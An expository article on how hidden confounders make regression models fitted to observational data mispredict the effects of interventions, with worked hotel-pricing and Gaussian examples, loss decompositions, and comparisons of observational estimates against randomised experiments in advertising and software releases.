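# How hidden confounding makes a model fitted to observational data fail under interventions, and when it does not

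## Observing an input and setting it

Regression predicts a numerical outcome Y from one or more inputs X. An analyst uses records of both to find a function f whose predictions f(x) are close to the outcomes, usually as measured by the squared loss (y − f(x))² averaged over cases. If the analyst had unlimited records and could pick any function, the regression function E[Y|X = x], which is the average outcome among cases with input x, would minimize this loss. A straight line fitted by least squares and a deep network trained on numerical targets both approximate this function.

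Causal inference studies what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the input. The regression function may predict this wrongly, because the cases with input x can differ from the other cases in ways that also matter for the outcome. A hidden confounder, which is an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome, creates such differences. Assigning the input at random in an experiment removes them, but experiments are often infeasible, unethical or too expensive. The analyst then has only observational data, meaning records of a system that nobody interfered with.

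*Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) uses the economist Susan Athey's example of hotel prices. Hotels raise their prices in peak season, when the rooms fill up anyway, so the records show high occupancy alongside high prices. An agency can use this relation to estimate occupancy from posted prices, but a hotel owner who uses it to set prices will wrongly conclude that raising them fills rooms.

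### A model as a list of assignments

A structural model describes how each variable gets its value, with one assignment per variable. For the hotel there are three. The season Z is peak or off-peak, with equal chances. The price X is high or low, and the hotel chooses it with an eye to the season: the high price on nine peak nights in ten, but on only one off-peak night in ten. Occupancy Y depends on price and season together. Some invented numbers:

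| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 95% | 85% |
| Off-peak | 50% | 40% |

The high price lowers the hotel's occupancy by 10 points in either season. Occupancy differs by 45 points between the seasons at either price. The analyst has the prices and the occupancy figures but no record of the season.

An intervention, written do(X = x) in Judea Pearl's notation, replaces the assignment for X with the constant x and leaves all other assignments unchanged. In *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, Sood and Shah (2026) state this as an invariance requirement, under which every variable that nobody intervened on keeps its old mechanism, given the values of its direct causes. Under do(X = high), the hotel charges the high price every night, whatever the season. The seasons still change and guests respond to price and season as before, but the season no longer influences the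 price.

### Two ways to average over the hidden cause

The list of assignments gives the joint distribution of the three variables as a product, p(z) p(x|z) p(y|x,z). The intervention removes the middle factor and leaves the outer two alone. Summing over the seasons then gives the distribution of the outcome after the intervention, a result known as the adjustment formula or backdoor formula:

p(y|do(x)) = ∫ p(y|x,z) p(z) dz

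The distribution of the outcome among cases that merely happen to have input x is

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,z) p(z|x) dz

The first factor under the integral is the same in both, so they differ only in how they weight z. When an analyst observes a high price, the price is evidence about the season, so the weights are p(z|x). If the owner sets the high price, it is no longer evidence about the season, and the weights are the seasons' ordinary frequencies, p(z).

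Of the hotel's high-price nights, 90% are peak nights, so average occupancy on them is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40 = 80.5%. On low-price nights it is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50 = 54.5%. The regression function therefore rises by 26 points from the low price to the high one. If the owner sets the price, half the nights at either price are peak nights, and average occupancy is 62.5% at the high price and 72.5% at the low one. These averages are the values of the causal function E[Y|do(X = x)], which falls by 10 points from the low price to the high one.

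The outcome is the sum of two parts, Y = Y' + h(Z). The confounding contribution, h(Z), comes directly from the hidden cause and is centred at zero, adding 22.5 points in peak season and subtracting 22.5 off-peak. The remainder, Y', is 72.5% at the low price and 62.5% at the high one, and in this example it coincides with the causal function. The regression function is 18 points too high at the high price and 18 points too low at the low price, because h(Z) averages plus 18 points on high-price nights and minus 18 on low-price nights.

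An analyst who had the season on record could apply the adjustment formula directly, under conditions that Schott (2026) lists in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*. One is a consistency condition, which holds automatically in a structural model. Another, often mild, is that every input value must have some chance of occurring at every value of the recorded variables. Those variables must also account for all the confounding, which is often unrealistic. In Schott's running example, a patient's health awareness influences both influenza vaccination and hospital admission, and it is very hard to measure soundly.

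### The same inputs, a different loss

Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, puts the two uses of a fitted function on the same scale by giving each its own expected squared error. Observational loss is the error on data like the training data:

∫∫ (y − f(x))² p(y|x) p(x) dy dx

Interventional loss is the error when someone sets the inputs at random:

∫∫ (y − f(x))² p(y|do(x)) p(x) dy dx

The factor p(x) appears in both, so the interventions draw their input values from the same distribution as the training data, with the same spread and correlations. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, adopt this as the natural case to study, since arbitrary interventions could shift the data in arbitrary ways. Other choices of input distribution are possible.

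In the hotel's records, half the nights have a high price. If the owner sets the price by tossing a coin, half the nights will still have one, so the function f receives the same inputs in the same proportions as before. Only the relation between input and outcome has changed, and the failure comes from that change. This differs from the failure of a network trained on daytime photographs that does badly at night because the inputs are unfamiliar.

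With occupancy written as a fraction, the losses for the hotel come out as follows.

| Function | Observational loss | Interventional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression function (54.5% at low price, 80.5% at high) | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| Causal function (72.5% at low price, 62.5% at high) | 0.051 | 0.051 |

On observational data, the regression function has by far the lower loss, and no function can do better. Under intervention, its loss more than quadruples. A price set by coin toss gives no information about the season, so even the best possible predictor then has a loss of 0.051. The remaining 0.032 comes from using the wrong function and equals the square of those 18 points. Vankadara and colleagues prove a decomposition of the same form for a linear model with Gaussian hidden causes. In that model too, the true causal coefficients have a larger error under intervention than the fitted ones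 have on observational data.

### Why more data does not settle the matter

A larger sample gives a better estimate of the joint distribution of X and Y, but even knowing that distribution exactly would not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Different causal models can produce the same distribution, which makes them observationally equivalent, and still give different predictions for interventions.

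The smallest example comes from *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026), a paper on controllers that learn from recorded demonstrations. A demonstrator sees a fair coin Z, which the records omit, and always chooses the action A that equals Z. The outcome Y copies the action in one world and the coin in another. Both worlds produce the same records, in which A and Y are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. If someone sets A to 1 regardless of the coin, Y is certain to be 1 in the first world but has only a one-half chance of being 1 in the second. Yu distinguishes this failure, which occurs even though both actions are common in the data, from one in which an action's consequences are unknown because the demonstrator never takes it.

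A second hotel could produce the same data without confounding. It has no seasons and sets its price by coin toss. At the high price, its occupancy is 85% on nine nights in ten and 40% on the tenth. At the low price, it is 95% on one night in ten and 50% on the rest. However long the records are, prices and occupancy figures without dates can't distinguish the two hotels. But at the second hotel, raising the price does increase average occupancy, from 54.5% to 80.5%. For any joint distribution of X and Y, drawing X from p(x) and then Y from p(y|x) gives an unconfounded model that reproduces it, so the data alone can never rule that model out.

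*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers systems of binary variables with independent noise. It shows that without hidden common causes, the causal graph and the observational distribution together determine the answer to every intervention, provided every combination of values has positive probability. This guarantee no longer holds when pairs of variables share hidden causes. Emadi constructs 2^m models on 2m variables that all have the same observed graph, including which pairs share a hidden cause, and the same uniform distribution of observations. Each model gives a different set of answers to interventions, so even unlimited observation leaves m yes-or-no facts about the system undetermined.

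Testing on held-out data does not help either. It is the standard guard against overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of one sample. But the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so the confounder affects them in the same way. At the first hotel, a test on held-out nights would give the regression function a score of about 0.018 and the causal function about 0.051, so the analyst would reject the causal function, which correctly answers the owner's question.

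### The observational floor

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, derive a lower bound on error from this kind of ambiguity, which they call the observational floor. They define the distance between two models as the share of permitted interventions on which the models give different answers. The floor is half the largest distance between any two models that fit the data perfectly. For any procedure that uses only observational data, there is at least one such model that, if true, would make the procedure's expected error at least this large.

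The proof compares the two models, P and P', which are a distance δ apart. Both are consistent with the data, so the procedure gets the same input whichever of them is true, and its output has the same distribution. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any output to P plus its distance to P' is at least δ, so at least one of the two expected distances is at least δ/2. The argument holds for any sample size and any procedure.

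The setting is narrower than the slogan "no observational learner can succeed" suggests. The variables are binary, the procedure already knows the direct causes of each variable and the form of the noise, and the cases are independent draws. In this setting, the floor stays above zero as the data grow only if some combinations of input values never occur and the models that still fit the data differ on those combinations. This is a gap in coverage rather than hidden confounding. The paper's experiments also involve a coverage gap. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images of three coloured digits in which the colour always went with the size of the number. With 60,000 training images, the networks made no errors on held-out images, but their outputs differed from the labels based on the digits' shapes on 26% of edits to a single digit. When one digit in ten got a random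 colour, the missing combinations appeared in the data and the error fell to 3% as the sample grew.

The proof, however, does not depend on why the two models are indistinguishable, so it also applies to hidden confounders. The two hotels are indistinguishable from their records, but their average occupancies under do(X = high) are 62.5% and 80.5%. Any estimate from the records will therefore be at least 9 percentage points off for one of them, even though every price occurs in every season. This worst-case bound does not measure how far off a fit will typically be, and it no longer holds under an assumption that excludes one of the two hotels.

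Emadi also gives an average-case result for a family of systems in which all the variables always show the same value and the unknown is which variables influence which. If the pattern of influences is chosen at random, every observational procedure has an expected absolute error of at least 1/4 when it predicts the probability of a randomly chosen effect, whatever the sample size. The ambiguity again comes from coverage, because the records never contain a case in which one variable differs from the rest.

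### Three different goals

The regression function is still the right choice for some purposes. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. A policymaker considering paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. The agency that estimates occupancy from posted prices also needs only a prediction in an unchanged world. Observational loss is therefore the right measure of its success, and replacing the regression function with the causal one would make its estimates worse. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this predictive inference and says that models for it need no causal interpretation. It also warns against giving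 them one. In its example using data on toy cars, the fitted relation between price and sales does not justify concluding that raising one car's price would barely change its sales.

The hotel owner wants to predict the outcome after an intervention, and interventional loss measures the error of such predictions. An economist may instead want a causal coefficient, which in a linear model is the change in the average outcome when someone raises one input by one unit and holds the others fixed. Least squares on confounded data generally returns coefficients ã that differ from the causal coefficients a.

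Errors in the coefficients matter differently when the goal is to predict after an intervention than when it is to estimate the coefficients themselves. In the linear model of Vankadara and colleagues, interventional loss weights each error by how much the inputs vary in that direction. Janzing wants the coefficients themselves, so he scores his simulations by the unweighted squared distance between the estimated vector and the true one. Suppose the hotel also charges for breakfast and has only ever changed that charge by a few cents. The fitted coefficient on breakfast could be very wrong and barely affect predictions of occupancy as long as the charge stays within that range, but an owner who is thinking of doubling the charge needs an accurate coefficient.

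## How a hidden common cause enters the fitted function

In a linear model, an exact formula gives the difference between the fitted coefficients ã and the causal coefficients a. A similar calculation for arbitrary functions shows how much confounding lowers the loss on observational data and raises it under intervention.

### The bias of a linear fit

Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a remainder:

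Y = Xa + E

Here X is a row of d inputs, a is the column of causal coefficients, and E is the unobserved part of the outcome, which includes the contribution of any hidden causes. All variables are centred at zero. If someone sets the inputs to x, the outcome becomes xa + E, and E keeps its usual distribution. A hidden confounder affects both X and E, so they are generally correlated in observational data.

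Least squares chooses coefficients that leave errors uncorrelated with every input. If an input were still correlated with the errors, a small change to its coefficient would reduce the loss further. The condition is Cov(X, Y − Xã) = 0, or equivalently

Σ_XY = Σ_XX ã

where Σ_XX is the matrix of variances and covariances of the inputs and Σ_XY lists the covariance of each input with the outcome. Substituting Xa + E for Y gives Σ_XY = Σ_XX a + Σ_XE. Setting the two expressions equal and multiplying by the inverse of Σ_XX leaves

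ã = a + Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE

Janzing writes the bias as Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XE. The factor Σ_XE lists the covariance of each input with the unobserved part of the outcome. Confounding enters through this factor, and if all its entries are zero, least squares recovers the causal coefficients a. The factor Σ_XX⁻¹ converts covariances into coefficients. With a single input, this means dividing by the input's variance, and with several correlated inputs, it also accounts for the correlations among them.

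The product of the two factors is the coefficient vector that least squares would give if the analyst could observe E and regress it on the inputs. So the fitted function is the causal function plus the best linear prediction of E, the unobserved part of the outcome, from the inputs.

Because of the inverse, the coefficient on an input can be biased even if that input is uncorrelated with E. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If X₁ has a covariance of 0.18 with E and X₂ has none, the formula gives a bias of 0.5 in the coefficient on X₁ and −0.4 in the coefficient on X₂. X₂ is useless for predicting E by itself, but subtracting 0.8 X₂ from X₁ removes variation unrelated to E, so the remainder predicts E better than X₁ does. So an analyst who knew that only X₁ was correlated with the hidden part still couldn't trust the coefficient on X₂.

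Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, work out the case of a single hidden confounder Z with variance 1. The inputs are X = bZ + N, where the vector b holds the influence of Z on each input and N is independent noise. The outcome is the causal part plus cZ plus noise of its own. The bias is then

Γ = c (Σ_NN + bbᵀ)⁻¹ b

The bias is zero if b = 0 or c = 0, so Z biases the fitted coefficients only if it influences both the inputs and the outcome. If b = 0, Z only adds noise to the outcome. If a = 0, the inputs have no effect on the outcome, and the fitted coefficients consist entirely of bias.

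### A fit with the wrong sign

The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign of a coefficient. In the sign-reversal example, Z, N and ε are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and

X = 3Z + N

Y = X − 10Z + ε

The analyst records X and Y but not Z. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1. The unobserved part of the outcome is E = −10Z + ε, whose covariance with X is −30. The variance of X is 9 + 1 = 10. The bias is therefore −30/10 = −3, and the fitted slope is 1 − 3 = −2.

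In the records, cases with an X one unit higher have a Z 0.3 higher on average. The higher Z lowers Y by 3, which more than cancels the gain of 1 from X itself.

The quality of the fit does not reveal the confounding. Substituting for X gives Y = −7Z + N + ε, with a variance of 49 + 1 + 1 = 51. The fitted line leaves an error of −Z + 3N + ε, with a variance of 11, so it accounts for 1 − 11/51, or about 78%, of the variance of Y (an R² of 0.78). No other function of X would account for more, because the regression function is a straight line when the variables are jointly normal.

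Now suppose someone sets X at random, with the same variance of 10 but independently of Z. The fitted line predicts −2x where the average outcome is x, so it is off by 3x on average, which adds 9 × 10 = 90 to its loss. The hidden cause and the noise add another 101, for a total of 191. Always predicting zero would give a loss of 10 + 101 = 111, and the causal function has a loss of 101.

Under intervention, the fit with an R² of 0.78 does much worse than predicting zero, and the causal function does best. The order is reversed on the observational records, where the mean squared error is 11 for the fit, 51 for predicting zero and 101 for the causal function.

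### Equal gain and loss

The figures 11, 101 and 191 are evenly spaced, 90 apart. This is no accident of the example, and it does not depend on linearity. Write the outcome again as Y = Y' + h(Z), where Y' is independent of Z given X, and let g(x) = E[Y'|x]. The regression function is then

E[Y|x] = g(x) + E[h(Z)|x]

The causal function is g(x) alone, because h(Z) averages to zero under an intervention. The regression function is g(x) + r(x), where r(x) = E[h(Z)|x] is the best prediction of the confounding contribution from the inputs.

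Let V be the variance of h(Z) and σ² the average variance of Y' around g(X). The causal function does not predict h(Z), so its loss is σ² + V both on the records and under intervention.

On the records, the regression function does predict part of h(Z). The error of a best prediction is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the part of h(Z) that remains has variance V − Var r(X). The observational loss of the regression function is

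σ² + V − Var r(X)

Under intervention, the function still adds r(x) to its predictions, but x no longer has any relation to Z. The added term is now pure error, and its variance comes on top of that of h(Z). The interventional loss is

σ² + V + Var r(X)

Confounding thus lowers the observational loss by Var r(X) and raises the interventional loss by the same amount. In the sign-reversal example, σ² = 1, V = 100, and r(x) = −3x has a variance of 90, so the observational loss is 101 − 90 = 11 and the interventional loss is 101 + 90 = 191. In the hotel example, the causal function's loss is 0.051, and the regression function's observational and interventional losses are 0.032 below and above it, respectively.

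In the linear model of Vankadara and colleagues, the amount gained and lost is ΓᵀΣ_XXΓ, the squared length of the bias weighted by the covariances of the inputs. Their general formula for the two losses reproduces all three figures of the example. (Readers who check will find a sign error elsewhere in that paper. The variance of the outcome at a fixed x under intervention has a minus where it needs a plus, which in the example would make it 11 − 90, a negative number.)

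The equality holds even when the hidden cause does more than add a term to the outcome. Suppose the effect of price depends on the season because off-peak guests react more strongly to price than peak guests. The regression function still minimizes observational loss, and the causal function still minimizes interventional loss. With squared loss, a function's loss exceeds the minimum by its mean squared distance from the minimizer, so in both settings the losses of the two functions differ by the mean squared distance between them. Additivity is needed only to give the causal function the same loss in both settings, which makes the regression function's interventional loss exceed its observational loss by exactly 2 Var r(X).

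The gap can grow even as the bias of the slope shrinks. Suppose the 3 in the example is replaced by a number b, so that X = bZ + N. The bias of the slope is −10b/(b² + 1), which is −5 for b = 1, −3 for b = 3 and about −1 for b = 10. A confounder with a stronger effect on the input can therefore bias the slope less, because the input also varies more. But the variance of r(X) is 100b²/(b² + 1), which rises from 50 to 90 to 99. With b = 10, the fitted slope is close to 0, not far from the true slope of 1, but nearly all of the hidden contribution has entered the fitted function. An economist who wants the slope would therefore prefer b = 10 to b = 1, while someone who has to predict outcomes across the whole range of X would prefer b = 1.

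### The gap for any function

Analysts often do not end up with the exact regression function, so it helps to know the gap between the losses for any function f. The error of f splits into three parts:

Y − f(X) = (Y' − g(X)) + (g(X) − f(X)) + h(Z)

The loss is the average of the square. Squaring produces the squares of the three parts and twice each of their products. The squares have the same averages in both settings, because the intervention changes neither the distribution of X nor that of Z. The products that involve Y' − g(X) average zero in both settings. That leaves twice the product of g(X) − f(X) and h(Z). Under intervention X and Z are independent and h(Z) is centred, so this product averages zero as well. On the records its average is a covariance. Subtracting the observational loss from the interventional loss therefore gives

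interventional loss − observational loss = 2 Cov((f − g)(X), h(Z))

For the fitted line in the example, (f − g)(X) = −3X and h(Z) = −10Z. Their covariance is 30 × Cov(X, Z) = 90, and twice that is 180, which equals 191 − 11.

Lemma 1 in Janzing's 2019 paper gives this identity without the factor 2, because the proof drops the 2 from the cross terms when it expands the square. In the example, the lemma would give a gap of 90. The slip changes a constant in the bound he derives from the lemma, but not the bound's form.

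The identity applies to functions that nobody would get from least squares. Here are the losses for lines of various slopes in the sign-reversal example:

| Slope of the line | Observational loss | Interventional loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 171 | 111 | −60 |
| 1 (causal) | 101 | 101 | 0 |
| 0 (always predict zero) | 51 | 111 | 60 |
| −1 | 21 | 141 | 120 |
| −2 (fitted) | 11 | 191 | 180 |

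The line with slope 2 has a lower loss under intervention than on the records, because it errs in the direction opposite to the confounding, and on the records that error adds to the effect of Z. The loss under intervention can therefore be higher or lower than the loss on the records, though for the regression function it is never lower.

As the slope moves from 1 down to −2, each further step reduces the observational loss by less and increases the interventional loss by more. Moving from 1 to 0 lowers the observational loss by 50 and raises the interventional loss by 10, while moving from −1 to −2 lowers the first by only 10 and raises the second by 50. Stopping short of the full fit can therefore help under intervention, whether because the function class is small or because a penalty shrinks the coefficients. It does not always help. If the confounder had instead pushed the slope from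 1 towards 0, shrinking the coefficient towards 0 would have moved it further from the true slope.

### Observational estimates against experiments

The hidden contribution h(Z) is known in the example because we specified it, but in practice it is unknown. The direct way to find out how much of it has entered an estimate is to run a randomised experiment on the same question and compare the results. Researchers have made many such comparisons. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) cite some in which well-designed observational studies agree with the experiments and others in which they differ substantially.

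One of the largest studies, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States from November 2019, with a median of about 7 million users each. Facebook randomly assigned the users in each advertiser's target audience to a test group or a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad won the auction for a slot on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, so the control group never saw the ad. Comparing the two groups gives the causal effect of the campaign.

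Users in the test group could see the ad, but in the median experiment only 77% saw it at least once. To imitate an advertiser who runs a campaign without an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared exposed with unexposed users in the test group. Exposure was far from random, and many exposed users would have bought the product anyway. People who spend more time on Facebook get more chances to see an ad, and they also tend to be more active elsewhere online, including on the advertiser's site. Facebook's system also favours users it predicts will do what the advertiser wants.

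The analysts had more than 5,000 recorded features per user with which to correct for this, among them age, interests, past activity and Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond. They used two methods, both with deep networks:

- Propensity score matching compares exposed and unexposed users who had a similar estimated probability of exposure.
- Double machine learning combines a model of exposure with a model of the outcome, and evaluates both on data that did not go into training them.

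The table gives the median lift. Lift is the number of extra actions the ad caused, as a percentage of the actions that exposed users would have taken without it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

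Most experiments tracked several outcomes, which made 1,673 comparisons in all. The double machine learning estimate differed from the experimental estimate by a statistically significant margin in about three quarters of them. It was usually closer to the experimental estimate than the raw difference between exposed and unexposed users was, so adjusting for the recorded features removed some of the bias.

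Gordon and colleagues think that the remaining error comes more from the data than from the models. Exposure depends on the state of each auction when it runs, which platforms typically do not store. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't show that hidden confounding accounts for the whole gap. Errors were larger in campaigns that reached a high share of the test group, where few unexposed users remained for comparison, and models of rare purchases are noisy anyway. The models typically overestimated the ads' effect by a large amount, as one would expect if the ads went to people who were already likely to buy.

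In a newer comparison, *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) found both a success and a failure in one dataset. They studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random subset of one group of devices. In another group, observed over the same two weeks of December 2022, some users had switched it on themselves. Each group had more than 400,000 devices. Those who opted in used their devices more, which could affect performance whether or not the feature did anything.

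For a general performance measure, the raw difference between devices with and without the feature was 1.21 in the opt-in group and 0.43 in the experiment. After Young and Dillon dropped devices without good counterparts and adjusted for the recorded variables, the observational estimates agreed with the experiment. The same procedure failed for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. It estimated a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment, and adjustment barely changed the raw estimate. The recorded variables predicted that outcome poorly, and Young and Dillon suspect that these variables did not capture an important common cause.

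The usual robustness check would not have singled out the faulty estimate. It measures how strong an omitted confounder would have to be to bring the estimated effect to zero. The confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both adoption and outcome for the faulty estimate, but only 1.3% for the accurate one. The check correctly indicated that the larger effect was real, but it was a poor guide to whether the estimated size was correct.

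### Separating the bias from the effect

Wu and colleagues consider what an analyst can gain by adding observational studies to an experiment. In their model, each observational study's estimate is the sum of the true effect, a bias specific to that study, and noise, much as the fitted coefficients are a plus Γ. The analyst sees only the sum. If the analyst has no information about the biases, the best combined estimate is the experiment's own, however many observational studies there are.

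Estimating the average bias from the same studies does not help. Wu and colleagues prove that the combined estimate then still equals the experiment's, but the calculated uncertainty shrinks, so the analyst becomes more confident without learning anything about the effect. The studies do help if their biases average zero, but there is usually no reason to believe that. Wu and colleagues propose adding studies of treatments known to have no effect. Any effect such a study finds, beyond noise, must be bias. If this bias comes from the same distribution as the other studies' biases, the analyst can estimate that distribution and correct for it.

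Experiments can also supply the missing information. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), a follow-up to the Facebook study, treats each campaign as one training case. The inputs are features of the campaign, including confounded ones such as the number of buyers who had recently clicked on the ad. The target is the effect measured in the campaign's experiment. The trained model then predicts the effects of campaigns that had no experiment.

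With 2,226 experiments, the predictions had an R² of 0.88 on campaigns outside the training data. Crediting the ad with every purchase made within seven days of a click, the industry's usual practice, gave an R² of 0.19. The confounded inputs do no harm here, because the model learns how they relate to effects that experiments have already measured. But the model needs many experiments, and they must resemble the new cases. With 50 experiments the R² was 0.37, and with the full set it fell to 0.72 for advertisers absent from the training data.

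## When a common cause leaves the fitted function unchanged

Under additive confounding, the regression function is g(x) + E[h(Z)|X = x] and the causal function is g(x). The two agree if and only if E[h(Z)|X = x] is the same at every x, in which case it must be zero because h(Z) has mean zero. X and Z can still be dependent, as long as this conditional mean does not vary with x.

If the hidden cause also changes the effect of the input, the outcome no longer splits into Y' and h(Z). The general condition comes from the two averaging formulas, which weight E[Y|x,z] by p(z|x) for the regression function and by p(z) for the causal function. They agree at x if

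∫ E[Y|x,z] (p(z|x) − p(z)) dz = 0

For the hotel's high price, the left side is 85 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 40 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 18, so the regression function is 18 points too high. The condition applies to each x separately, so a fit can be right at some inputs and wrong at others. Suppose X = Z + N and Y = X + XZ + ε, with all sources standard normal. Z then changes the slope of Y in X, and the left side is x²/2. The regression function is correct at x = 0 and too high everywhere else.

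### Assigning the input at random

If someone assigns the inputs at random, p(z|x) equals p(z), so the integral is zero however the hidden causes affect the outcome, and the analyst does not need to know what those causes are.

The equality describes the assignment procedure, but a particular set of records can depart from it. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, note that chance differences between the groups can be severe in a small trial. Randomisation only ensures that these differences average zero over all possible assignments and shrink as the trial grows. Participants who break the protocol or drop out can also bring back systematic differences. In a natural experiment, where circumstances seem to have assigned the input at random, researchers have to argue from those circumstances that the condition holds.

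### Recording the common causes

An analyst with data on all the common causes can add them to the model's inputs. With the season included, the hotel's fitted function has four values, one for each price in each season. Each value is also the occupancy that would result if the owner set that price in that season. These values are enough to price a particular night.

To estimate the average effect, the analyst still has to average over the seasons with the adjustment formula. Greenland and colleagues call this step standardisation, and its weights should be each season's share of the population of interest. If 60% of next year's nights are peak nights, instead of half, average occupancy will be 67% at the high price and 77% at the low one.

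Averaging over groups can change some measures of effect even without confounding. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, Z is 1 for half of the treated and half of the untreated. The treatment raises the risk of the outcome from 60% to 80% if Z = 1 and from 20% to 40% if Z = 0. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of the outcome with treatment by the odds without it, is 2.67 in both groups. Averaged over the two groups, the risk is 40% without treatment and 60% with it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Logistic regression estimates odds ratios, so its coefficient on the treatment can change when the analyst adds Z, even though Z is not a confounder.

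The records do not need to contain every common cause. Suppose adjusting for diet, exercise, drinking and smoking is enough to estimate how breast implants affect the time until breast cancer. Greenland and colleagues present a theorem showing that the analyst can leave out drinking and smoking if drinking is unrelated to implants among women with the same diet and exercise habits, and smoking is unrelated to cancer among women who are alike in all the other respects. The analyst can use data to test both conditions, but not the assumption that adjusting for all four factors is enough.

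Adjusting for a rough measurement of a common cause removes only part of the bias. In the sign-reversal example, where the causal slope is 1 and the fitted slope is −2, suppose the analyst records W = Z + δ, where δ is another standard normal variable. Adding W to the regression moves the slope on X only to −1.73. Schott describes a better method, which uses two proxies for a patient's health awareness: the number of cancer screenings and the occurrence of traumatic injuries. Influenza vaccination should not affect injuries, and screening should not affect hospital admissions for respiratory disease. Adjusting for either proxy in the ordinary way generally leaves some bias. Proximal causal inference uses both to correct the adjustment formula, under further assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden cause.

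### Effects that cancel

A hidden variable can also influence both input and outcome and still leave the regression function unchanged. In the symmetric example, Z, N and ε are independent standard normal variables, and

X = |Z| + N

Y = X + Z + ε

The values z and −z are equally likely and have the same effect on X, so they remain equally likely among cases with any given x, and E[Z|X = x] = 0. The regression function is therefore x, the same as the causal function, and its loss is 2 both on the records and under intervention.

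Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, give a more extreme case. A hidden variable U is standard normal, the input is U², and the outcome is a multiple of the input plus U. U therefore completely determines the input and accounts for the rest of the outcome. Leaving it out still causes no bias, because U and U² are uncorrelated.

In the symmetric example, the fitted line still gives the right average outcome when someone sets X, but the spread of outcomes changes. In the records, a high X indicates that Z is far from zero in one direction or the other, so Y varies more there. The variance of Y around the line is 1.5 at x = 0 and about 5.5 at x = 4, whereas it is 2 at both values if someone sets X. A prediction interval based on the records would therefore be too narrow at x = 0 and much too wide at x = 4. Greenland and colleagues similarly note that a comparison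 of two groups of patients can be confounded for five-year survival but not for ten-year survival.

The cancellation also depends on the exact form of Z's effect on the outcome. If Z contributed Z + 0.5(Z² − 1), the regression function would be 0.25 too low at x = 0 and about 1.75 too high at x = 4. The chapter *Simpson’s Paradox, Confounding, and Collapsibility* (2013) in Judea Pearl's book *Causality* therefore singles out stable cases, in which the absence of confounding does not depend on the exact strength or shape of the influences. Random assignment is stable in this sense, unlike the symmetric example.

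An analyst cannot tell from X and Y alone whether such a cancellation has occurred. Suppose X copies a hidden variable W that has the same distribution as X in the symmetric example, and Y depends on W exactly as it depends on X in that example's records. The data would be the same, but setting X would not change Y. To rely on the cancellation, the analyst has to know from outside the data how Z enters both assignments.

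### A weaker condition for a limited class

When an analyst fits a straight line, or chooses from some other limited class of functions, a weaker condition is enough, namely that h(Z) is uncorrelated with every function in that class.

In the expansion of the observational loss from the previous section, the only term that involves both f and h(Z) is 2 Cov((g − f)(X), h(Z)). If h(Z) is uncorrelated with f(X) for every f in the class, this term equals 2 Cov(g(X), h(Z)) for all of them. Confounding then changes every function's loss by the same amount, so the function with the lowest observational loss also has the lowest interventional loss. If the class contains g, the learner finds g, and its observational and interventional losses are equal. If not, the learner finds the best approximation to g in the class.

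If the class contains all functions, this condition is equivalent to the original one. The class then includes r(x) = E[h(Z)|x], whose covariance with h(Z) equals its own variance, so that variance must be zero and r must be constant. For linear functions, it is enough that each input is uncorrelated with h(Z).

The linear-versus-quadratic example shows the difference. Z, N and ε are again independent standard normal variables, and

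X = Z + N

Y = X + 2(Z² − 1) + ε

The confounding contribution h(Z) = 2(Z² − 1) has variance 8. Its covariance with X is 2E[Z³], which is zero, so the least-squares line has the causal slope of 1.

A quadratic function can do more. Among cases with input x, Z is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so Z² averages x²/4 + 1/2, and h(Z) averages (x² − 2)/2. The quadratic fit is therefore

x + (x² − 2)/2

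| Function | Observational loss | Interventional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 11 | 11 |
| Linear fit | 9 | 9 |
| Quadratic fit | 7 | 11 |

The added term has variance 2, so by the law of equal gain and loss, the quadratic fit's mean squared error is 2 lower than the causal function's on the records and 2 higher under intervention. On the records, the quadratic accounts for 36% of the variance of Y, compared with 18% for the line. Under intervention, it does no better than always predicting zero. Its slope is 1 + x, which has the wrong sign for x below −1. With enough data, a deep network would learn the same curve, because the quadratic is the exact regression function.

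The confounder leaves the fitted line unchanged only because its effect has no linear component. If Z contributed 2(Z² − 1) + 2Z, the slope of the linear fit would be 2 instead of 1. Janzing uses the link between the function class and the form of the confounding to derive a bound that covers whole function classes at once.

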